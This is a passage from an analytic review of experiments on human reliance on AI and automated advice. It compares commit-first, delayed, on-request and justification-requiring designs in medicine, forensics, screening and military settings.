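The commit-first design beat immediate advice on both tasks, by a small but statistically significant margin. About 70% of its advantage over having no algorithm was already present in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the algorithm's prediction for that case. The researchers concluded that people had learned from its predictions in earlier cases. This learning is a benefit, but it also means the first answers were not fully independent of the algorithm. As in the 2021 experiment, copying the algorithm would have earned a higher score still.

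*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) focuses on wrong advice. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. The AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the assessment before judging, and the rest judged first. Across this and a second experiment, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment first.

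The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. Officials see the system's assessment first and then confirm or change it. According to figures Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Some of this agreement may be genuine, but the officials never record their own judgment before seeing the system's.

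Experts doing their normal work may behave differently from online volunteers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before clicking a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their diagnosis. The answer key for each image was the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists.

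| | AI shown at once | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

The differences are small, and with 19 participants the experiment could not measure them precisely. But they fit the expected pattern, in which commit-first users resist bad advice better and use good advice less. On these figures, committing first gains four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, committing first would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and the AI in this experiment was wrong on 6% of findings.

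The study also contains a test of anchoring. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above that threshold should look similar. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the commit-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group hardly revised its answers, so most of its jump must reflect the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference between the groups is a rough estimate of the flag's effect. The effect was mostly on findings that were not urgent, and the two groups reported flagged critical findings about equally often.

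Two experiments with physicians had conflicting results. In the 2026 trial *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, by then an old model. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The three-point gap was not significant, and the true difference could plausibly range from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher than those who answered first, by 8.9 points.

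In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. They did best when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst with no advice. Those who diagnosed before seeing the advice processed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

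Part of the explanation may be that the physicians had little to gain from resisting the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87%, well above the physicians' 75%, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. Under those conditions, a design that protects people from bad advice can help only a little.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied a related arrangement, in which a second reader reviews marks that a first reader has already made. It used mammograms from 220 women, with either an AI or a radiologist as first reader. Four other radiologists then made the final decisions, which were right 80.8% of the time after an AI's reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. The difference arose mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

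The second readers were not especially deferential to the AI. Their odds of correcting a first reader's error were about twice as high if the error came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. Even so, across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists upheld 201 of 394 false alarms, but added a false alarm of their own in only 55 of the 998 readings where the first reader had correctly found nothing. Some of this gap reflects images that would mislead any reader. The study cannot show how much is due to anchoring, because no second reader recorded an answer before seeing the first reader's marks.

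### Defending the first answer

The main objection to commit-first designs is that people become attached to the answer they recorded and reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. In their study, radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. These revisions covered about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI.

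They should probably have revised many more. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they still disagreed on 11% at the end. Since exactly one side is right when they disagree on a yes-or-no finding, the 4-point gap in accuracy means the AI was right on 7.5 of those 11 points and the radiologists on 3.5. The AI was therefore right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The answer key is open to dispute, because the radiologists behind it agreed only weakly and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. But it would have to be badly wrong to justify a revision rate of 5%.

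Fogliato and colleagues suggest several causes. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, people dislike discarding work they have done, and they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The interface may have made matters worse. It put a red triangle beside each finding the AI had flagged and a check mark beside each one the radiologist had reported, but the radiologist had to notice any mismatches unaided.

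People hold more firmly to their first judgment when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. A person with an even chance of switching would have about a 37% chance with one more point of confidence. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the result does not simply reflect confident people being right more often. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

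Other experiments show that people do not always cling to their first answer. In the follow-up on defendants and loans, final answers were better than first answers. Among Everett and colleagues' physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the consultation in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The most direct evidence comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, where physicians who had committed to a diagnosis gained more from good advice that contradicted them than physicians who saw the advice at the start.

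People may find it easier to revise a list of answers than a yes-or-no judgment. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study listed several diagnoses and next steps, so they could add an idea from the AI without admitting a mistake. Changing "present" to "absent" on an X-ray means reversing the first answer. Designers could make reversals easier by labelling the first answer as provisional and asking the user to decide each disagreement. They could also send disagreements to someone who has no first answer to defend. Breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with arbitration to settle the cases where they differ.

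### Systems that criticise the user's answer

A critiquing system waits for the user's answer and then comments on it. For example, a doctor enters a prescription and the system warns that the dose is high for a patient with weak kidneys. If it finds no problem, it can display nothing. Guerlain and colleagues tested such a system as early as 1999.

A critique has two advantages over a rival answer. It interrupts the user only when there is something to discuss, and it names a particular fact to check, which may be easier to accept than a bare contradiction. But it does little to help a user who is stuck and has no answer to criticise.

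The system also has to read the user's answer, which creates a problem when the system is a language model. Everett and colleagues had physicians who answered first paste their diagnoses into the model along with the case, and told the model to analyse the case independently. The model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the model answered first. The model had apparently anchored on the physician's answer. A physician who saw it agree might take this as confirmation, even though the agreement came partly from their own answer. The remedy is to store the model's answer before it receives the user's.

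### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a similar problem with information they get from other people. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* (2025) describes research by the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, who found that fingerprint experts declared a match more often if they had heard that a witness placed the suspect at the crime scene. The witness may be right, but the experts are supposed to report only what the fingerprints show. If the witness's account has influenced them, a court will count that account twice.

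Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. A fingerprint examiner first analyses and documents the mark from the crime scene, and only then sees the suspect's print. In an expanded version for other kinds of expert judgment, a case manager releases the most relevant information first and holds back anything that might mislead. The 2025 article recommends this for psychiatrists and psychologists who assess defendants, arguing that experts cannot remove their biases through willpower or self-awareness. It makes a good case that bias is a real problem in these assessments, but does not test whether the procedure reduces it.

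Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, did test the sequencing part. They had 308 people, most of whom had no experience of such work, apply a standard risk scale to a fictitious sex offender, which put his risk of reoffending below average. Some participants also read alarming details that were irrelevant to the scale, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. All participants then decided how far their own assessment should depart from the scale's result.

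| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After applying the scale | 72% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |

Hiding the details completely had a large effect, but delaying them had almost none. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if sequencing had no effect than if it helped. The experiment used one case and did not include other parts of the expanded procedure, such as explicitly considering alternative hypotheses. The scale also consisted of a few factual questions, so the first step left little room for bias in any group.

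Most participants in the middle row had a sound result in front of them before they read anything misleading, yet they departed from it. Commit-first designs have the same weakness, because people who start with a good answer can still abandon it after seeing a wrong recommendation. Forbidding revisions would solve that problem, but it would also prevent people from learning anything from the machine.

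### When person and machine share the same bad data

Commit-first designs catch errors by comparing the person's answer with the machine's, which fails if the same fault has corrupted both. In the earlier example, the machine was right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80. Suppose 8 of the machine's 10 errors come from faulty data that also mislead the person, while their remaining errors are unrelated.

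| | Unrelated errors | Eight shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they disagree | 26 | 13 |
| Machine errors that show up as disagreements | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 3% | 10% |

The person and the machine are each exactly as accurate as before. They now agree more often, which is reassuring, but their agreement is wrong about three times as often. The user has followed every step correctly and has no warning of the problem.

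The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in roughly this position. If the soldiers had judged the track before seeing the computer's classification, they might well have concluded that it was a missile, seen that the classification matched, and fired with more confidence. By calling someone with a wider view of the airspace, they could have gotten an answer based on different evidence.

Relying on the same data can limit what a second judgment adds, even when the data are accurate. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts about each defendant that the algorithm used, plus race and gender. A judge who meets the defendant might notice something the algorithm has no record of, but these participants could only weigh the same facts differently.

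A user's first answer can also lack independence if the machine has prepared the evidence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. Whichever source they read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary could not shift one formed from reviews. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

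The same thing could happen wherever software filters or summarises what people see, even in settings as different from shopping as air defence. An analyst who reads an AI's summary of a surveillance report and records a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation has not answered independently. To get an independent answer, the designer has to show the analyst the original report before the summary, and preferably some evidence that the AI has not used.

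## Delaying the answer or showing it only on request

Unlike a commit-first design, a delayed or on-request display holds back the machine's answer without requiring the user to do anything in the meantime. Designers therefore cannot tell from the record whether anyone used the time to think.

### What the wait is for

Suppose an airport screener sees an X-ray of a suitcase, and the software's verdict appears ten seconds later. The designer hopes the screener will study the image, suspect that a dark shape is a knife, and compare the verdict with that suspicion. If the verdict is "clear", the screener has to settle whether the shape is a knife. A screener who saw "clear" at the start might never have noticed the shape.

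A delay works only if the screener can see the evidence during the wait. If the image and the software's verdict appear together after ten seconds, the screener has had nothing to form a hypothesis about. The screener also needs a reason to examine the image, such as knowing that the software makes mistakes or having to answer for the result, because someone who intends to accept the verdict anyway can ignore the image until the verdict appears.

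A designer can leave the wait idle or have the user do part of the task during it. The 30-second wait in the 2021 experiment was idle. A screener could instead be asked to circle anything suspicious before the verdict appears. This is close to a commit-first design, and it records what the screener noticed. It should work better than an idle wait of the same length, but none of the experiments described here compared the two.

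### Slow algorithms

The best evidence that an idle wait helps comes from Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. In online and in-person studies, they gave people simple visual recognition tasks and varied only how quickly an algorithm responded. When the response was slow, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to reflect on their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's.

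But a delay can also affect people's opinion of the machine without making them think about the case. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people relied less on an algorithm that took longer. Participants thought slow predictions were of lower quality if they came from an algorithm, but not if they came from a person. According to Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, the work covered nine studies in which 1,928 participants judged predictions about matters such as sports results, sales and employee absence.

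Park and colleagues' participants became better at telling good algorithms from bad ones, but if people merely trust a slow algorithm less, they will accept fewer right recommendations as well as fewer wrong ones. The tasks may explain why the two sets of results differ. Someone looking at a picture can make an estimate while waiting, but someone waiting for a sales forecast may have little to work on and may treat the delay as a clue to the algorithm's quality.

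Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that a delay may even lead users to trust a system too much, if they equate a longer response time with higher quality. It also raises the question of whether designers should tell users that a delay is deliberate. A false processing message leaves users to guess what the delay implies about the system. An honest message, such as "look at the image first; the answer will appear in ten seconds", explains the purpose of the delay, so users have less to misread.

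### Giving doubtful cases more time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, did not delay the AI's answer but tested whether more time alone makes people rely less on an answer already on the screen. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

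In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the AI was also wrong in seven of these cases, so participants must have accepted most of its genuine errors. The likely reason is that the reversed predictions clashed with the facts on the screen, while the genuine errors involved students whose results were surprising given those facts. Extra time doesn't help people find evidence against a recommendation when the information they have contains none.

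Rastogi and colleagues then considered how to divide limited time among decisions. Their rule gives people the most time when the AI has low confidence and the least when it has high confidence. They proved this is optimal if extra time raises accuracy in low-confidence cases and lowers it in high-confidence ones. Extra time could lower accuracy because a person who reconsiders a recommendation that is nearly always right will mostly introduce mistakes.

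They tested the rule on 479 people, who again predicted students' results. This time the participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked.

| | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
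| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to cases where the AI had low confidence barely helped unless a confidence label also showed people why they had more time. The label alone may explain the benefit, because no group saw it without the change in timing. People who had both still did much worse on the AI's low-confidence errors than people without AI, who had the same 25 seconds, so the extra time did not undo the harm of seeing a wrong answer first.

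The results also cast doubt on the assumption behind the proof. In high-confidence cases, people given 10 seconds and no label agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people given 17.5 seconds for every case. The researchers suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because the rule made them spend the most time on its weakest predictions.

### Letting the user ask

Showing a recommendation only on request adds almost no time when the user doesn't want help. It may also avoid reactance, which is resistance to unsolicited advice that contradicts one's own idea. Buçinca and colleagues gave this as a reason to let people choose when to see a recommendation.

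Showing advice only on request depends on users recognising when they need help. Someone who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask, and for someone who always asks immediately, the design only adds a click to an ordinary display. In the data for Buçinca and colleagues' later program, people low in need for cognition seldom asked. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which less confident people sought more advice. Some of those people will be beginners, who benefit most from good advice but are least able to recognise bad advice. On-request display therefore offers little protection to beginners who ask every time.

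Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often participants in the 2021 experiment pressed the button, but if many did not, that alone could explain a large fall in overreliance. Suppose people open only three-quarters of the wrong recommendations and follow 64% of those they open, the same rate as with immediate advice. They will then follow about 48% of all wrong recommendations, which is the average for the three forcing designs. Researchers can separate unopened advice from rejected advice by recording each request and reporting how often people follow the wrong recommendations they open. But people probably ask more often in hard cases, so this rate is not directly comparable with the rate for immediate advice.

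How often people ask also depends on how much time they have. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a planning task in which participants matched missiles to missions and could call on automation for help. When the researchers tightened the time requirements towards the end, participants called on the automation significantly more often, although their problem-solving strategies did not detectably change. If people generally behave this way, users of an on-request display will ask for more recommendations when they have less time to check them.

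### When time is short

Time pressure usually increases overreliance when people see the AI's answer from the start. When they answer first, the effect is weaker and depends on which stage they have to rush.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders using logic puzzles. Participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. They could go over the limit, but the timer turned red.

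| | Score: no timer | Score: timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer | Seconds per puzzle: timer | Overreliance: no timer | Overreliance: timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Commit-first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The overreliance figures include cases where people followed an inferior recommendation as well as a wrong one. The timer raised overreliance by 18 points when people saw the advice immediately, a significant increase, and by a less certain 8 points when they had to commit to an answer first. Scores fell little in either group, partly because inferior medicines still earned half a point. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 70%, so people under time pressure did only slightly better than the AI alone.

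Immediate advice looks better if speed matters. At these average speeds, a person under pressure would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with immediate advice and 17 with the commit-first design. But they would also lose more points to bad choices with immediate advice, about 8 compared with 5, so the commit-first design is better if bad choices do enough harm.

Some people overrelied much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues explored the design implications among participants who received a random mixture of displays under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the half who overrelied more scored 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half scored about the same with either display and were faster with immediate advice. A system could therefore require a first answer only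 from people it has observed tending to accept bad advice, though the experiment did not test such a system.

Time pressure may also change who overrelies. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed shifts. Overreliance in the first shift predicted later overreliance only when that first shift was timed. This result is only suggestive, because the groups compared had just 59 and 41 people. The timer did not significantly raise overreliance on immediate advice, perhaps because people who had worked with it kept working quickly after it was removed.

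In a commit-first design, people can be short of time before their first answer or when deciding whether to revise it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two periods separately. The effect of less time to examine the case depended on the task. With more time for the final decision, people were more likely to follow the AI, although they generally stuck to their first answers. Allowing plenty of time for the first answer but little for revision is therefore likely to reduce overreliance and increase underreliance.

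Experiments have produced different results on whether people under time pressure do better when advice comes before or after their own judgment. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen luggage X-rays with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Having less time made decisions worse, and the aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own inspection. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people under pressure scored about equally well with either order. The difference may come from how the researchers limited time. The luggage screeners had a fixed time for each image, so early advice could not save them any, whereas the puzzle solvers could move on as soon as they had an answer, and early advice helped them do so. This suggests showing advice second when each case has its own fixed time, and first when people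 can use the time they save on other cases and the machine is reliable enough.

Whether relying on an aid under time pressure does harm also depends on how reliable the aid is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time, which improved results if the aid was highly reliable and worsened them if it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a finding by Rice and Keller that helps to explain the improvement. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, whereas people under pressure complied and did at least as well as the aid. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, however, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and time pressure never improved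 their results.

Experts also rely on AI more when hurried, though the increase may be small. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a version of the weight-of-advice measure, the experts' average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Experts with more years on the job relied on the AI less.

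It is less clear that time pressure led these experts into more errors. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for a particular DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without. The final estimates in these cases were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But with only 19 cases in each condition, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency.

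The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Time pressure may also have changed which advice they followed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that experts tended to follow the AI more closely when it agreed with their own mistaken estimate, and that this tendency was weaker under the countdown.

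There is much less evidence about withholding advice under time pressure. La Rosa and Beretta cite the pathology experiment to support their warning about time-critical work, but the experts in that experiment saw the AI's estimate at once. Swaroop and colleagues list on-request display among the designs that still need testing under time pressure. The warning is still reasonable for fixed waits, which take the same time even when the user has nothing left to check. A 30-second wait would have used about half the time the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado.

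## Requiring reasons, assumptions or alternatives before acceptance

Requiring a justification, unlike imposing a delay, makes the user write down a reason, an assumption or an alternative answer that a colleague can read. But the user usually does this after seeing the recommendation, so they have to question an answer that may already have shaped their view.

Suppose an emergency doctor is examining a patient with chest pain, and the software recommends sending the patient home. The software's designer could require the doctor to do any of four things before accepting the recommendation.

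| Demand | What the doctor might enter | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Write a reason | "Normal heart tracing, and the pain gets worse when I press on the chest" | Accepting without looking at the evidence |
| Name an assumption | "The pain began long enough ago for the blood test to show heart damage" | Following advice that is usually sound but depends on something untrue of this patient |
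| Consider how the advice could be wrong | "A blood clot in the lung could also cause this" | Overlooking another explanation |
| Complete a partial explanation | The missing part of a risk score that the software has left unfinished | Accepting a calculation without following it |

A doctor who meets one demand may still miss an error that another demand would have helped them catch. The reason in the table is sensible, for example, but it doesn't address whether the nurse took the blood sample too early.

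### Expecting to answer for a decision

In the oldest relevant experiments, researchers told people that they would have to justify their performance later. These experiments grew out of a flight simulation described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response and told the students what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, an overreliance rate of 65%.

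Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). They rated their agreement after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that led them to do it.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 2000 study of accountability in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required people in flight simulations to justify their strategies and results. These people made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall. RAND's commentary *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) adds that the effect appeared when people were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check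 the gauges, which accountability for speed alone would discourage.

The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Airline pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

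Accountability may matter more when an aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. People with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants whom the researchers had made accountable. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and its participants were not soldiers.

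In most such experiments, a researcher was present and may have seemed like an authority figure. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to remove that influence. Forty people played a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in the resources they shared, their own scores and their partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of being observed, because one group thought nobody would see what it did.

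### Explaining a decision after making it

Expecting to justify a decision gives people an incentive to examine the evidence differently while they are deciding. An unexpected request for a reason afterwards comes too late to do this. Suppose a radiologist knows that a colleague will ask about some of the day's cases, but not which ones. The radiologist has an incentive to look at each X-ray for evidence that would satisfy the colleague. Another radiologist accepts the AI's answer and is only then asked to enter a reason. The easiest response is to repeat the AI's explanation or look for something that supports its answer. Both radiologists may end up writing the same reason, even though they had different incentives when they looked at the X-ray.

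Research on accountability between people supports this distinction. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock that found accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know the audience. A known audience makes it easier to prepare an acceptable answer rather than an accurate one. For instance, an operator whose supervisor likes the software can safely write that its advice seemed sound. In an earlier study by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed either shifted those views or thought about them in a more complex way.

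A reason box could still affect later decisions. After a few cases, users expect the box and may look for evidence with it in mind. For this to work, they need to believe that someone will read their reasons and might challenge them. Otherwise, the reasons can turn into boilerplate. Requiring a specific observation from the original evidence should also help, because users cannot copy it from the machine's explanation. These are inferences from the accountability research, since neither Skitka and colleagues' experiment nor Wilkins's tested a box requiring a reason at every decision.

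### Reminders to verify

The demand has to require a response from the user. In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students used the same flight simulation in crews, half with one person and half with two. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The researchers also varied what they told students beforehand.

| Training before the task | Wrong instructions followed, of six | Overreliance |
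|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, and people tend to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 | 43% |

Neither the word "Verify" nor telling students that they must check made a significant difference, although students told they must check followed somewhat fewer wrong instructions on average. Only students taught about the two kinds of automation error, and how to avoid them, followed significantly fewer wrong instructions. They still followed more than two in five, and the training did not reduce errors of omission.

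Checking was easy in this experiment because the correct information was on the same screen. The students could also ignore the reminder without consequence. A stricter design might require them to enter the gauge reading before following an instruction, which would be difficult without looking at the gauge.

### Who is accountable for a weapon

Cummings applies the accountability research to military software. She is concerned that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their decisions. Physical distance from the target and the feeling that the computer made the choice both contribute to this. Her example is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She argues that such touches can make planning an attack feel less serious.

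Cummings expects accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies. Her one concrete design suggestion is to involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. She suggests that a computer may act as another member of the group, so that people hand some of their responsibility to it too.

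In the NASA experiment, two-person crews made neither significantly more nor significantly fewer errors than people working alone. This does not support the idea that adding a person makes automation errors worse, but it also suggests that a second person is not much of a safeguard. The second person had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the displays, so a dedicated checker might do better.

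Cummings's suggestion still allows for a separate check. One named person could be responsible for the decision while another independently examines the evidence and records an answer. The danger she describes arises when several people share one decision and each assumes that someone else, or the computer, has checked it.

Requiring operators to justify a decision might reduce the moral buffer by making them state the judgment as their own. "I judge this aircraft hostile because it has turned towards us and has not answered two calls" is harder to attribute to the computer than a click on "Accept". Cummings does not test this.

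### Naming the assumptions behind a plan

Ghosh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of two kinds of question, in a study of people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks. Systems that write reports or code often show their planned steps so that users can spot a misunderstanding before relying on the result. But users can accept a plausible plan as uncritically as any other recommendation.

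The researchers recruited 214 people online and gave each of them five tasks, including analysing product reviews, tidying up the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article. Each task came with an AI plan and a draft based on it. In three tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, completed their assigned forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. If a participant accepted flawed work in this feedback, the researchers counted it as overreliance.

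There were four conditions:

- **No prompt** (60 people): participants simply clicked to continue.
- **Assumptions** (45 people): they picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if** (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both** (59 people): they answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

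Looking for assumptions can reveal that a plan depends on something untrue. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a step in the plan that seemed to rely on information missing from the source document.

The table lists the significant differences in the main experiment. Cramér's V and *r* measure effect size on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, ignoring direction. Values around 0.1 are conventionally considered small.

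| Measure | Result | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lower with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.19 | .008 |
| Correctly judging whether the work had an error | More often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.12 | .04 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with no prompt | V = 0.12 | .03 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.12 | .03 |
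| Mental demand of the prompt | Lower with assumptions than with both | r = 0.12 | .01 |
| Helpfulness of the prompt | Higher with both than with assumptions | r = 0.17 | .0001 |
| Helpfulness of the prompt | Higher with both than with what-if | r = 0.10 | .01 |

With these group sizes, a V of 0.19 corresponds to a gap in overreliance of at most about 19 percentage points. Overall task workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Using both prompts did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition, though people rated the combination most helpful.

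According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. But the assumptions group differed significantly only from the what-if group, which had the highest overreliance of the four conditions. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group with no prompt, so the test does not establish that asking for assumptions is better than asking for nothing. The test also treats each person's three answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

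Another analysis in the paper, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. Its accuracy estimates are 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both, 52% with no prompt and 58% with what-if, the exact reverse of the order in the raw data. Its estimates are also higher for the tasks with planted errors, where accuracy in the raw data is lower. The simplest explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded wrong answers as right ones in this analysis.

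If so, the percentages are error rates, and people who named assumptions were wrong 33% of the time, compared with 52% for people with no prompt. That would be a substantial benefit, but the paper gives two very different p-values for this comparison, .002 and .33, and a correction for multiple comparisons could hardly explain the gap. It is still uncertain whether the prompt reduces errors compared with no prompt.

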